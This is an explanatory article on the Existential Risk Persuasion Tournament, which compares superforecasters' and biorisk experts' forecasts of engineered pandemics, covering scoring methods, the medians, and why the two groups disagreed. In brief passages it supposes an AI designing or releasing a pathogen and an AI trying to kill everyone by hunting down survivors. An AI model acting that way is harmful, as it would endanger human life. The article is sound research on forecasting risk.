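# Superforecasters and biorisk experts on engineered pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

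## How the tournament was run and who took part

An engineered pandemic is a large outbreak of a disease whose pathogen people have deliberately altered. How likely one is, and whose estimate deserves weight, are open questions. There is no agreed case of an altered pathogen killing people worldwide, so estimates rest on judgement rather than past frequency. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, collected such judgements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had records of accurate prediction, and 80 experts on threats to humanity, and paid them to forecast those threats and persuade one another.

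In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, FRI's own account of the biological questions, Williams reports that the median biorisk expert gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, compared with 4% for the median superforecaster. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the median was 1% among biorisk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters.

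### Superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, chose its best forecasters by their first-year results and called them superforecasters. They make up about 1.5% of a pool of volunteers, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). For the XPT, FRI recruited through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs later tournaments. FRI accepted people already labelled superforecasters in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, and people who had since come top in the company's own short-run contests.

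"Short-run" here means questions that resolve within about two years. There are reasons to expect some of the skill to extend beyond them. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the Good Judgment work showed ordinary people matching and perhaps beating experts in some domains. Superforecasters have also been well calibrated on subjects as different as economic output and pandemics, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI, says they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists in a single field. If the skill is a general habit of weighing evidence, it should carry over to new topics.

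Nobody has scored a superforecaster on a horizon of 78 years, such as the one from 2022 to 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on how to design such a tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded much of the objection that long-range accuracy soon falls to chance. They expected the best performers to be people who promptly revise short-range beliefs as news comes in, more than long-range visionaries. Someone forecasting that far ahead has seen very little of the relevant news. The paper also recommended practice at judging probabilities below 1%, where most of the superforecasters' answers on extinction fell. Hadshar sees only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects or to events unlike any in the past, and an engineered pandemic is both. The biorisk experts had no long-range record either, but they knew the subject.

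### Four stages of forecasting

Matt Clancy describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them into online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, where they discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts. Next, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, and participants could revise again. Finally, they saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams and could update once more. Because participants could revise at each stage, FRI could check whether they changed their forecasts after discussion within their own group or only after debating the other group.

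Participants still made their own forecasts, but each merged team also wrote a shared "team wiki". It gave the best argument for the team's median forecast, reasons someone might forecast higher or lower, and the points on which members still disagreed. These wikis are the main source of information about the participants' reasoning.

The tournament had 59 questions. Fourteen concerned biology, and FRI required everyone to answer three of those. A superforecaster who took part recalled in a LessWrong post, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions to focus on and encouraged them to work on others too. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one remembered having about a dozen teammates, mostly with anonymous usernames. Clancy reports that participants typically spent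 dozens of hours on the work.

### Prizes for accuracy and for predicting other people

*Open Thread 222* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers interested in existential risk, advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000 for about three hours a week over a few months. Tetlock's team told applicants in the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their written reasons were.

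FRI could promise ordinary accuracy prizes for questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030. Tournaments usually score such questions with a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

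Rules of this kind give similar scores to people who disagree about rare events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, and the median biorisk expert gave 1.22%. If no such pandemic occurs, their Brier scores will differ by about 0.00014. Even a prize that FRI can award in 2030 therefore gave people little financial reason to choose one forecast over the other.

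For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Organisers divide forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median, and pay a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and that median. They can pay the prizes the same week, without waiting to see what happens. Suppose the other team's median for the chance of a pandemic by 2100 is 4%, and Anna predicted 5% and Bob 10%. Anna missed by one percentage point and Bob by six, so the squared distances are 1 and 36, and Anna's prize is 36 times Bob's.

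In the XPT, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would answer. According to one superforecaster's account on LessWrong, the comparison left out anyone the participant had interacted with.

Rewarding forecasters for guessing each other's guesses can encourage them to seek the truth under some conditions. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if all three answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. The first two are no longer stable if at least one forecaster is sure to do the serious modelling, the others know it, and everyone expects careful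 people to reach the same answer, because the others' best way to match that forecaster is then to do the modelling too.

In a randomised experiment, people working under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with no accuracy incentive. But the experiment could only use questions whose answers soon became known. Hadshar judges that there is too little evidence to establish that good reciprocal scores go with accuracy decades ahead. The method also assumes that careful people will converge on one answer, which is hard to assume in this tournament because the two groups still disagreed after months of argument.

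Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for ignoring specialist knowledge that others have missed, since it will not be reflected in the other team's median. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams are unlikely to miss such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But the XPT had only 14 biorisk experts, and if only 14 people are in a position to learn some fact about laboratory practice, the same calculation gives about 23%. The superforecaster on LessWrong had a similar worry, that the scoring discouraged people from relying on evidence that is hard to articulate or verify and encouraged groupthink, but thought these incentives were weak enough that the wish to be accurate might have outweighed them.

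### The biorisk experts

FRI looked for experts by advertising and by writing to academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by field from their publications and work history, and a third person settled the cases where they differed. (Hadshar's post reverses the totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own tables show 88 superforecasters answering a single question.)

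Of the 80 experts, 14 counted as specialists in biological risk. Eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors, one was a professor and two had advisory or strategic jobs in relevant organisations; some held more than one of these roles. Six worked in health security, which is the protection of populations from outbreaks and biological attack. Two worked in technology policy, two in infectious disease forecasting and two in computational biology. Only the remaining two, a synthetic biologist and a bioengineer, came from the fields closest to making an engineered pathogen.

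The recruitment channels probably also affected how worried the group was at the start. About 42% of all the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and in which many people treat human extinction as a leading concern. The 42% covers experts in every field, and there is no separate figure for the 14 in biology. Williams writes that the group "shouldn't be taken as a representative sample" of biorisk experts. In reply to a reader's question about this, FRI said it would expect its 14 to be more concerned about catastrophe than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference, but that it was unclear what a representative sample of the field would look like.

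Because the group was small and picked in this way, its median forecast cannot represent the opinion of biosecurity specialists in general, although people often quote it that way. The group can still have good arguments, and some of its members may know a great deal.

### Three thresholds, and what participants could not debate

FRI asked about pathogens at three levels of severity, and asked about engineered and other pathogens separately at each.

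| Threshold | Definition | How FRI asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% question | A pathogen kills more than 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period | In the main tournament, with debate and written reasons, for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Catastrophe | At least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die | In surveys before and after, without written reasons |
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | In surveys before and after, without written reasons |

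With a world population of about eight billion in 2022, the first threshold means roughly 80 million deaths and the second roughly 800 million. The third, extinction, requires far more deaths, because FRI defined it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, or fewer than one survivor in 1.6 million. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave about eight million people. Someone can therefore consistently think the 1% event is fairly likely and extinction is almost impossible.

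FRI kept catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared creating information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. Hadshar traces the concern to the project's funders. The tournament paid people to write detailed, persuasive reasons for their forecasts and share them with other teams, and a persuasive case that a pathogen could kill nearly everyone would have to explain how. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had listed this problem among the ten challenges facing any tournament of this sort. FRI instead asked for numerical forecasts without reasons, in one survey at the start and another at the end.

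Extinction from AI was a compulsory question in the main tournament, and participants argued over it for months. For engineered pathogens, they debated the 1% question, on which the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about 2.5. FRI never asked them to defend their forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens, which differed a hundredfold. Participants could apply what they had learned in the 1% debate to the extinction question, but no one on the other side was assigned to test their reasoning about whether a very bad pandemic would lead to human extinction.

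All 89 superforecasters and all 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took its headline figures for catastrophe and extinction from the second survey, so the biorisk experts' 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is the median of seven answers. Across all fields, about 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters, by one reader's count in the discussion of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

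## Forecasts of engineered pandemics and where the two groups differ

### Pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity

On the 1% question, the biorisk experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every date and for both engineered and non-engineered pathogens. The table gives each group's median at the end of the tournament.

| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
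|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, biorisk experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

For engineered pathogens, the experts' median forecast was about five times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2050, and about 2.5 times for 2100. The gap between the medians was 6.5 percentage points for 2050 and almost the same for 2100, at 6.25 points, because each group added only about two points for the second half of the century. On this question, the groups mainly disagree about how dangerous the years up to 2050 will be.

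The two groups also differ on whether engineered pathogens are the bigger threat. The median expert thought an engineered pathogen was more likely than any other kind to kill 1% of humanity by each of the three dates. The superforecasters' median forecasts were lower for engineered pathogens than for others up to 2050, but slightly higher by 2100.

Answers also varied a lot within each group, and some experts differed from each other by more than the two groups' medians did. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* plots the individual answers for engineered pathogens by 2100. About one superforecaster in ten answered roughly zero, and about one in ten gave more than the experts' median of 10.25%. Two or three of the 14 experts were at or below the superforecasters' median of 4%, while at least two gave more than 25%.

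### Arguments for higher and lower forecasts

Williams summarises the reasons given in the team wikis. The teams included both groups, so the wikis usually don't show which group an argument came from. Williams also warns that some people contributed more to the wikis than others did.

For non-engineered pathogens, teams could start from historical frequencies. Most estimated that diseases killing 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a probability of about 20–24% by 2100 if nothing changes. Both groups' final forecasts were far lower, usually because of modern medicine, including antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history struck populations with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as when smallpox reached the Americas. It argued that few such populations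 remain in a connected world, so a comparable death toll would require a pathogen new to everyone. Teams also listed factors that could raise the risk, including faster travel, ageing populations, climate change and changes in land use.

Engineered pathogens have no comparable history, and forecasters disagreed about what to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful attacks, while others would include attempts, suspected attacks, or cases where someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. They had the same disagreement about laboratory accidents and near misses. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave them a base rate of zero for most biological weapons questions. For attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, however, they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the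 Second World War.

The base rate of zero engineered pandemics gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower forecast to the experts'. If the past 78 years had carried the same 10.25% risk that the median expert gave for the years to 2100, the world would still have had about a 90% chance of avoiding an engineered pandemic. With the superforecasters' 4%, the chance would have been 96%. Because the absence of such a pandemic is nearly as likely under either forecast, the disagreement has to rest on how the future will differ from the past.

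Most teams thought technology would make pathogens easier to create or alter and let more people do so. Several forecasters also said that making a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one. In one wiki, the two remaining disagreements were over how hard it is to engineer a virus lethal enough to meet the criteria and how likely anyone is to use such a virus successfully if it exists. Specialist knowledge should help most in judging how hard the engineering is, but only two of the biorisk experts worked in fields close to it. Most of the group therefore relied on other people's judgement about it, as the superforecasters did.

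The experts' medians imply that the risk falls after 2050, although one would expect it to keep rising if dangerous techniques continue to spread. The experts may have expected defences to catch up. Clancy suggests another explanation, that some participants expected AI to transform the economy or end humanity before 2100, leaving fewer years in which an ordinary engineered pandemic could happen. When he adjusts for this, the experts' figure for 2100 rises from 10.25% to 14.62%, and the superforecasters' rises only from 4% to 4.16%. He had no forecasts of very fast economic growth specific to the biorisk experts, so he used those of AI experts. The 14.62% figure therefore depends on the two groups having similar views about such growth.

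Many forecasters thought biological weapons had little strategic value because they are difficult and expensive to develop, cannot be aimed reliably, and have no record of working well. One participant could not see why a state would choose them over "bullets, poisons, nukes, and so on". Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, that a small group might want to kill as many people as possible, and that technology might make such weapons cheaper or easier to control. The argument about strategic value gives good reason to doubt that governments with something to lose would use these weapons deliberately. It is much weaker for groups that want indiscriminate killing, and it does not apply to accidents.

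Forecasters discussed medical defences mostly in relation to natural disease, where they could point to past successes. A team debating AI thought that AI might help people design both biological weapons and countermeasures, but that producing vaccines at scale would still take time. That delay matters more for a fast-spreading pathogen, and the teams were optimistic about vaccines mainly for slower ones.

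### From catastrophe to extinction

For the two worse outcomes, the table shows medians from the second survey, which included seven biorisk experts. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe. This gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would be to go on to kill nearly everyone.

| Pathogen and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
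|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | about 1 in 560 |
| Not engineered, biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1 in 85 |

For engineered pathogens, the hundredfold gap on extinction is roughly the product of three smaller gaps. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts thought that a pandemic killing 1% of humanity was about 2.6 times as likely, that such a pandemic was about 1.5 times as likely to become a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe was about 27 times as likely to end in extinction. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone than about whether a terrible engineered pandemic would happen.

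The experts' high figure is specific to engineered pathogens, so general pessimism does not explain it. Their median forecast for a catastrophe from a non-engineered pathogen was slightly lower than the superforecasters'. They also gave such a catastrophe about a 1 in 85 chance of ending in extinction, close to the chance the superforecasters gave for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen.

A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people. For example, three experts might put catastrophe at 1%, 3% and 10%, and extinction at 1%, 0.003% and 2% respectively. The medians would be 3% and 1%, a ratio of 1 in 3, but none of the experts would believe that a catastrophe has a 1 in 3 chance of ending in extinction. The first would put that chance at 100%, the second at 1 in 1,000 and the third at 1 in 5. With seven respondents, the real answers could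 easily be like this.

The figures also depend on the source and the method. Clancy takes the medians for catastrophe from FRI's full report as 0.85% and 4%, which would make the ratios 1 in 85 and 1 in 4. He also uses the yearly risks he infers for the most dangerous period to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic past the 1% threshold leads to extinction. He gets 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. Dividing the medians for 2100 instead gives 0.25% and about 10%. The experts' estimate is about twenty times the superforecasters' by the first method and about forty times by the second.

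Individual forecasts of extinction vary far more than the medians do. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the main tournament's extinction questions, none of which covered pathogens. After he converted the forecasts to yearly risks and removed the zeros, the 95th percentile forecast was about 489,000 times the 5th percentile forecast for extinction from AI, and about 5,800 times for nuclear weapons. Between 3% and 6% of participants, most of them superforecasters, entered a risk of exactly zero. Grilo supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low. Given how widely individual forecasts range, a hundredfold gap between two medians is less remarkable.

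Hadshar's account of the debate over extinction from AI includes some arguments that also bear on extinction from pathogens. The most common argument for a low forecast was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard. Participants pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, who alone would exceed the threshold. One team wrote in its wiki that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible biological weapon. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has yet thought of. That reply assumes an advanced AI, so it doesn't obviously support a high forecast for a pathogen released by people.

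To defend 1 in 3, one would have to argue that an engineered catastrophe would probably come from someone trying to kill everyone, and that such a person would have a good chance of succeeding. Some respondents may also have taken "extinction" loosely, to mean the collapse of civilisation or the death of 99% of people. The superforecasters' ratio is easier to defend using the arguments that participants wrote down. But the experts had no chance to write theirs down, and those who knew the most about the subject may have had the strongest reasons to withhold their arguments.

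### The same comparison for AI

Participants debated both catastrophe and extinction from AI. The experts were about 30 AI specialists, and the superforecasters were mostly the same people as before.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
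| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their forecast for extinction from AI was about eight times as high. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, which is 1 in 4 for the AI experts and about 1 in 6 for the superforecasters. So the two groups nearly agreed about what would follow an AI catastrophe and disagreed mainly about whether one would happen. On engineered pathogens, the superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction than about whether one would happen.

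Part of the reason may be that participants did not debate extinction from pathogens. The superforecasters may also have seen a real difference between AI and engineered pandemics. An AI trying to kill everyone could keep looking for survivors in remote places, whereas a disease dies out when it runs out of people to infect. That would explain why they gave an AI catastrophe a 1 in 6 chance of ending in extinction and an engineered pandemic only 1 in 80.

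According to Williams, every group in the tournament thought pathogens were less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8% for all pathogens combined, 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. Their extinction forecasts were proportionally further apart, at 0.012% for pathogens, 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

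### Accidents, attacks and a mismatch

FRI also asked about specific ways a biological disaster could begin. The table gives median forecasts of the number of events by 2050.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attacks by states killing over 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by others killing over 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states killing over 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
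| Attacks by others killing over 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |

Both groups expected many more attacks than history would suggest. There is one case in the twentieth century of a state killing over 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and no suspected case of anyone else doing so. The experts expected 10.5 countries to be widely thought to have biological weapons programmes by 2050, while the superforecasters expected seven. The experts were also more certain about which countries had programmes. The median expert predicted that 95% of a panel of specialists would agree that Russia had one, and that 8.5% would agree that the United States did. The superforecasters' figures were 80% for Russia and 30% for the United States.

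The experts' median forecasts in the last two rows seem hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no attacks would kill 100,000 people by 2050, but on the 1% question, their median was an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million people by then. Any attack that killed 80 million would also count as one that killed 100,000.

Accidents could arithmetically account for the difference, but this seems implausible. An engineered pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would count towards the 8% without being an attack, and the experts forecast 0.5 laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people. If the whole 8% came from these escapes, about one in six would have to kill 80 million people, which is a high share when an escape needs only 1,000 deaths to count. This explanation would also mean that the arguments about the strategic value of biological weapons had almost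 no influence on the experts' forecasts.

A simpler explanation is that participants may have read the question differently. FRI spoke of an "expected number" of laboratory escapes because the origin of an outbreak may never be certain. If a panel later judges that there is a 30% chance it came from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 of an event. But participants could have answered this kind of question with either the most likely number or an average weighted by probability. Someone who thinks there is an 8% chance of one huge attack should answer 0 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The superforecasters' 0.038 looks like an average. If most of the experts gave the most likely number, their zero is consistent with an 8% chance. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a later sample of 46 experts gave a median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic killing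 100,000 people. That comes to about 8% over 28 years, and the most likely number would still be zero. The experts' 1.4 for attacks by states suggests that some of them gave averages, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The number of respondents could also matter. Most of the biology questions were optional, and Williams notes that few experts answered some of them, so the medians of zero and 8% may come from different people. Even if the same people answered both questions, the medians can conflict without any one person's answers being inconsistent.

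One of Williams's own two explanations is that participants did not connect their overall forecasts with their forecasts for particular pathways. This is plausible because the tournament did not require the answers to be consistent. The superforecasters' answers are consistent, though. They forecast about 0.19 attacks killing 100,000 people and gave a 1.5% chance of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million. If there were no accidents, about one in twelve of those attacks would have to kill 80 million people.

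She also suggests that the experts were thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. None of the 14 questions on biology mentions AI. FRI defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, and an AI acting by itself may not be any of these. If so, a pathogen designed and released by an AI could count towards the 1% question without counting as an attack. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because even the AI experts gave only a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2050, and a pathogen was one of several mechanisms they discussed. For it to be the main explanation, the biorisk experts would have to have been more worried about AI than the AI experts were, or to have expected an AI to cause a pandemic that killed more than 1% of humanity but less than 10%.

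Such a pandemic would probably count under the AI questions too, if it were severe enough. FRI asked for the probability that AI "will cause" extinction, which covers any means, including a pathogen. Participants did read it this way. According to one team's wiki in Hadshar, many forecasters cited an AI developing or releasing a pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Another team doubted this scenario, arguing that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. Because the same event could fall under both headings, adding the forecasts for AI to those for engineered pathogens would count some disasters twice. Some participants may also have counted such a pandemic only under AI, in which case their forecasts for engineered pathogens leave out part of the risk.

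## Why discussion did not bring the groups together, and who has been more accurate

### What changed between the two surveys

The two groups disagreed more about the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at the end of the tournament than at the start. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median fell by an order of magnitude between the first survey and the second, while the biorisk experts' median rose slightly. The final medians were 0.01% for the superforecasters and 1% for the experts, so the first must have been roughly 0.1% and a little below 1%. The experts' median therefore went from somewhat under ten times the superforecasters' to a hundred times.

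Both groups also cut their forecasts of extinction from non-engineered pathogens about tenfold, while their forecasts of catastrophe changed much less. So both came to doubt that a natural disease could kill nearly everyone, but only the superforecasters became more doubtful about an engineered one. The debate over AI may have contributed, because much of what participants said in it about the survival of remote populations applies to any disease. The experts may have accepted this argument for natural pathogens but thought that someone trying to kill everyone could find a way to reach those populations.

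Some of the change may come from practice with very small numbers. Few people have experience telling a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. In separate surveys of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Superforecasters are probably much less sensitive to wording than the public, but their tenfold change was also much smaller.

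FRI checked whether dropouts had caused the changes and found the same pattern among people who answered both times. But the median of the experts' seven remaining answers is the fourth highest, so one person changing their mind could explain its slight rise. Nobody knows what the seven experts who dropped out would have answered. The fall in the superforecasters' estimates is better evidence because far more of them completed the second survey.

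These changes provide little evidence about persuasion, since participants did not debate extinction from pathogens. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much on the questions they did debate, despite months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments.

### Possible reasons for the lasting disagreement

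Karger and colleagues say this result would be puzzling if participants had patiently weighed evidence and updated as probability theory prescribes, because they would then normally have treated a well-informed opponent's considered opinion as evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They support this explanation with the forecasts about AI. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

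A lack of feedback explains the biological forecasts less well. If it were driving the groups apart, their disagreement should grow with the time horizon, but on the 1% question for engineered pathogens, the gap stops growing after 2050, and as a ratio it shrinks. A lack of feedback can also let any forecast persist, high or low, so it can help explain why neither group changed its mind but not why the experts started out more worried.

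Several participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, people had been working for months and the organisers no longer required them to post in the forum. Another, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster, said only about a third of the group took part in the discussion. A third participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Some forecasts were also careless. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The superforecaster who described the tournament on LessWrong thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that further discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks. Others had better experiences, and one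 said most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

FRI later tested whether closer engagement would help by running an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Karger told 80,000 Hours that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but converged very little. They also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but the best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

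This makes it unlikely that better discussion alone would have settled the tournament's dispute over AI. It is weaker evidence about pathogens, because FRI chose the 22 people for their strong disagreement, and they were arguing about machines that did not yet exist. Some of the dispute about engineered pandemics is about things people can test now, such as how difficult the laboratory work is.

Each group also had some reason to discount the other, since the superforecasters had the forecasting record and the experts knew the subject. One participant suspected that experts were biased towards overrating the risks and superforecasters towards underrating them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The LessWrong author wrote that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that it was hard to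 get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree.

These are personal recollections, mostly about AI, and they can't show how much distrust mattered. But distrust would have been hard to overcome on biology. Experts used anonymous usernames, so they could demonstrate their knowledge only through argument, and careful experts would have left anything hazardous out of their arguments. Few of the experts also had specialist knowledge of pathogen engineering for others to defer to.

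Karger thinks discussion failed to bring the groups together partly because of deeper differences in outlook. Participants who gave high forecasts for one risk tended to give high forecasts for others. This may reflect general beliefs about how fragile the world is or how well governments respond to danger, and an argument about one technology would not change those beliefs.

The pathogen forecasts give this idea some support. People who think civilisation is fragile should expect any catastrophe to be more likely to end in extinction. Going by the medians, the experts' probability that a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen would lead to extinction was six to seven times the superforecasters'. For an engineered pathogen, it was about 27 times. A general view about fragility could explain the six- to sevenfold difference common to both kinds of pathogen, but the further factor of about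 four for engineered pathogens needs a separate explanation. This split is rough, and fragility does not explain why the experts thought a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was slightly less likely to happen than the superforecasters did.

The way FRI found its experts probably explains much of the initial difference between the groups. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts across all fields had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who choose such work are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. They have probably also heard the usual counterarguments, so they would seldom learn anything new from a comment thread.

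If the groups disagreed only because of how the tournament's experts were selected, experts recruited with less regard to existential risk should agree with superforecasters. In FRI's later studies of near-term biological risk from AI, experts and superforecasters have given fairly similar forecasts. But those studies mostly concern outbreaks killing around 100,000 people, and the tournament's biorisk experts did not give higher forecasts than the superforecasters for attacks of that size either. The later agreement may therefore be due more to the questions than to the choice of experts. The most direct test would be to ask a broad sample of biologists and biosecurity specialists the extinction question, which nobody has done.

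### The first 38 results

Some of the missing feedback arrived in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. (The total of 172 presumably counts the parts of the 59 main questions separately.) Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. According to the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

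Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, a much larger gain than choosing the better of the two groups would have given.

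The two groups' scores were nearly equal, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more, and experts overestimated progress in climate technology more. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. In climate technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

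Specialists in AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The biorisk experts may have given higher forecasts because they also expected faster progress in biotechnology, but these results don't show in general when specialists are right to expect rapid change.

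FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Because so many of the questions were about things that did not happen, 38 results may be too few to detect a modest relationship. So far, a superforecaster's good record gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 0.01% to one of 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen.

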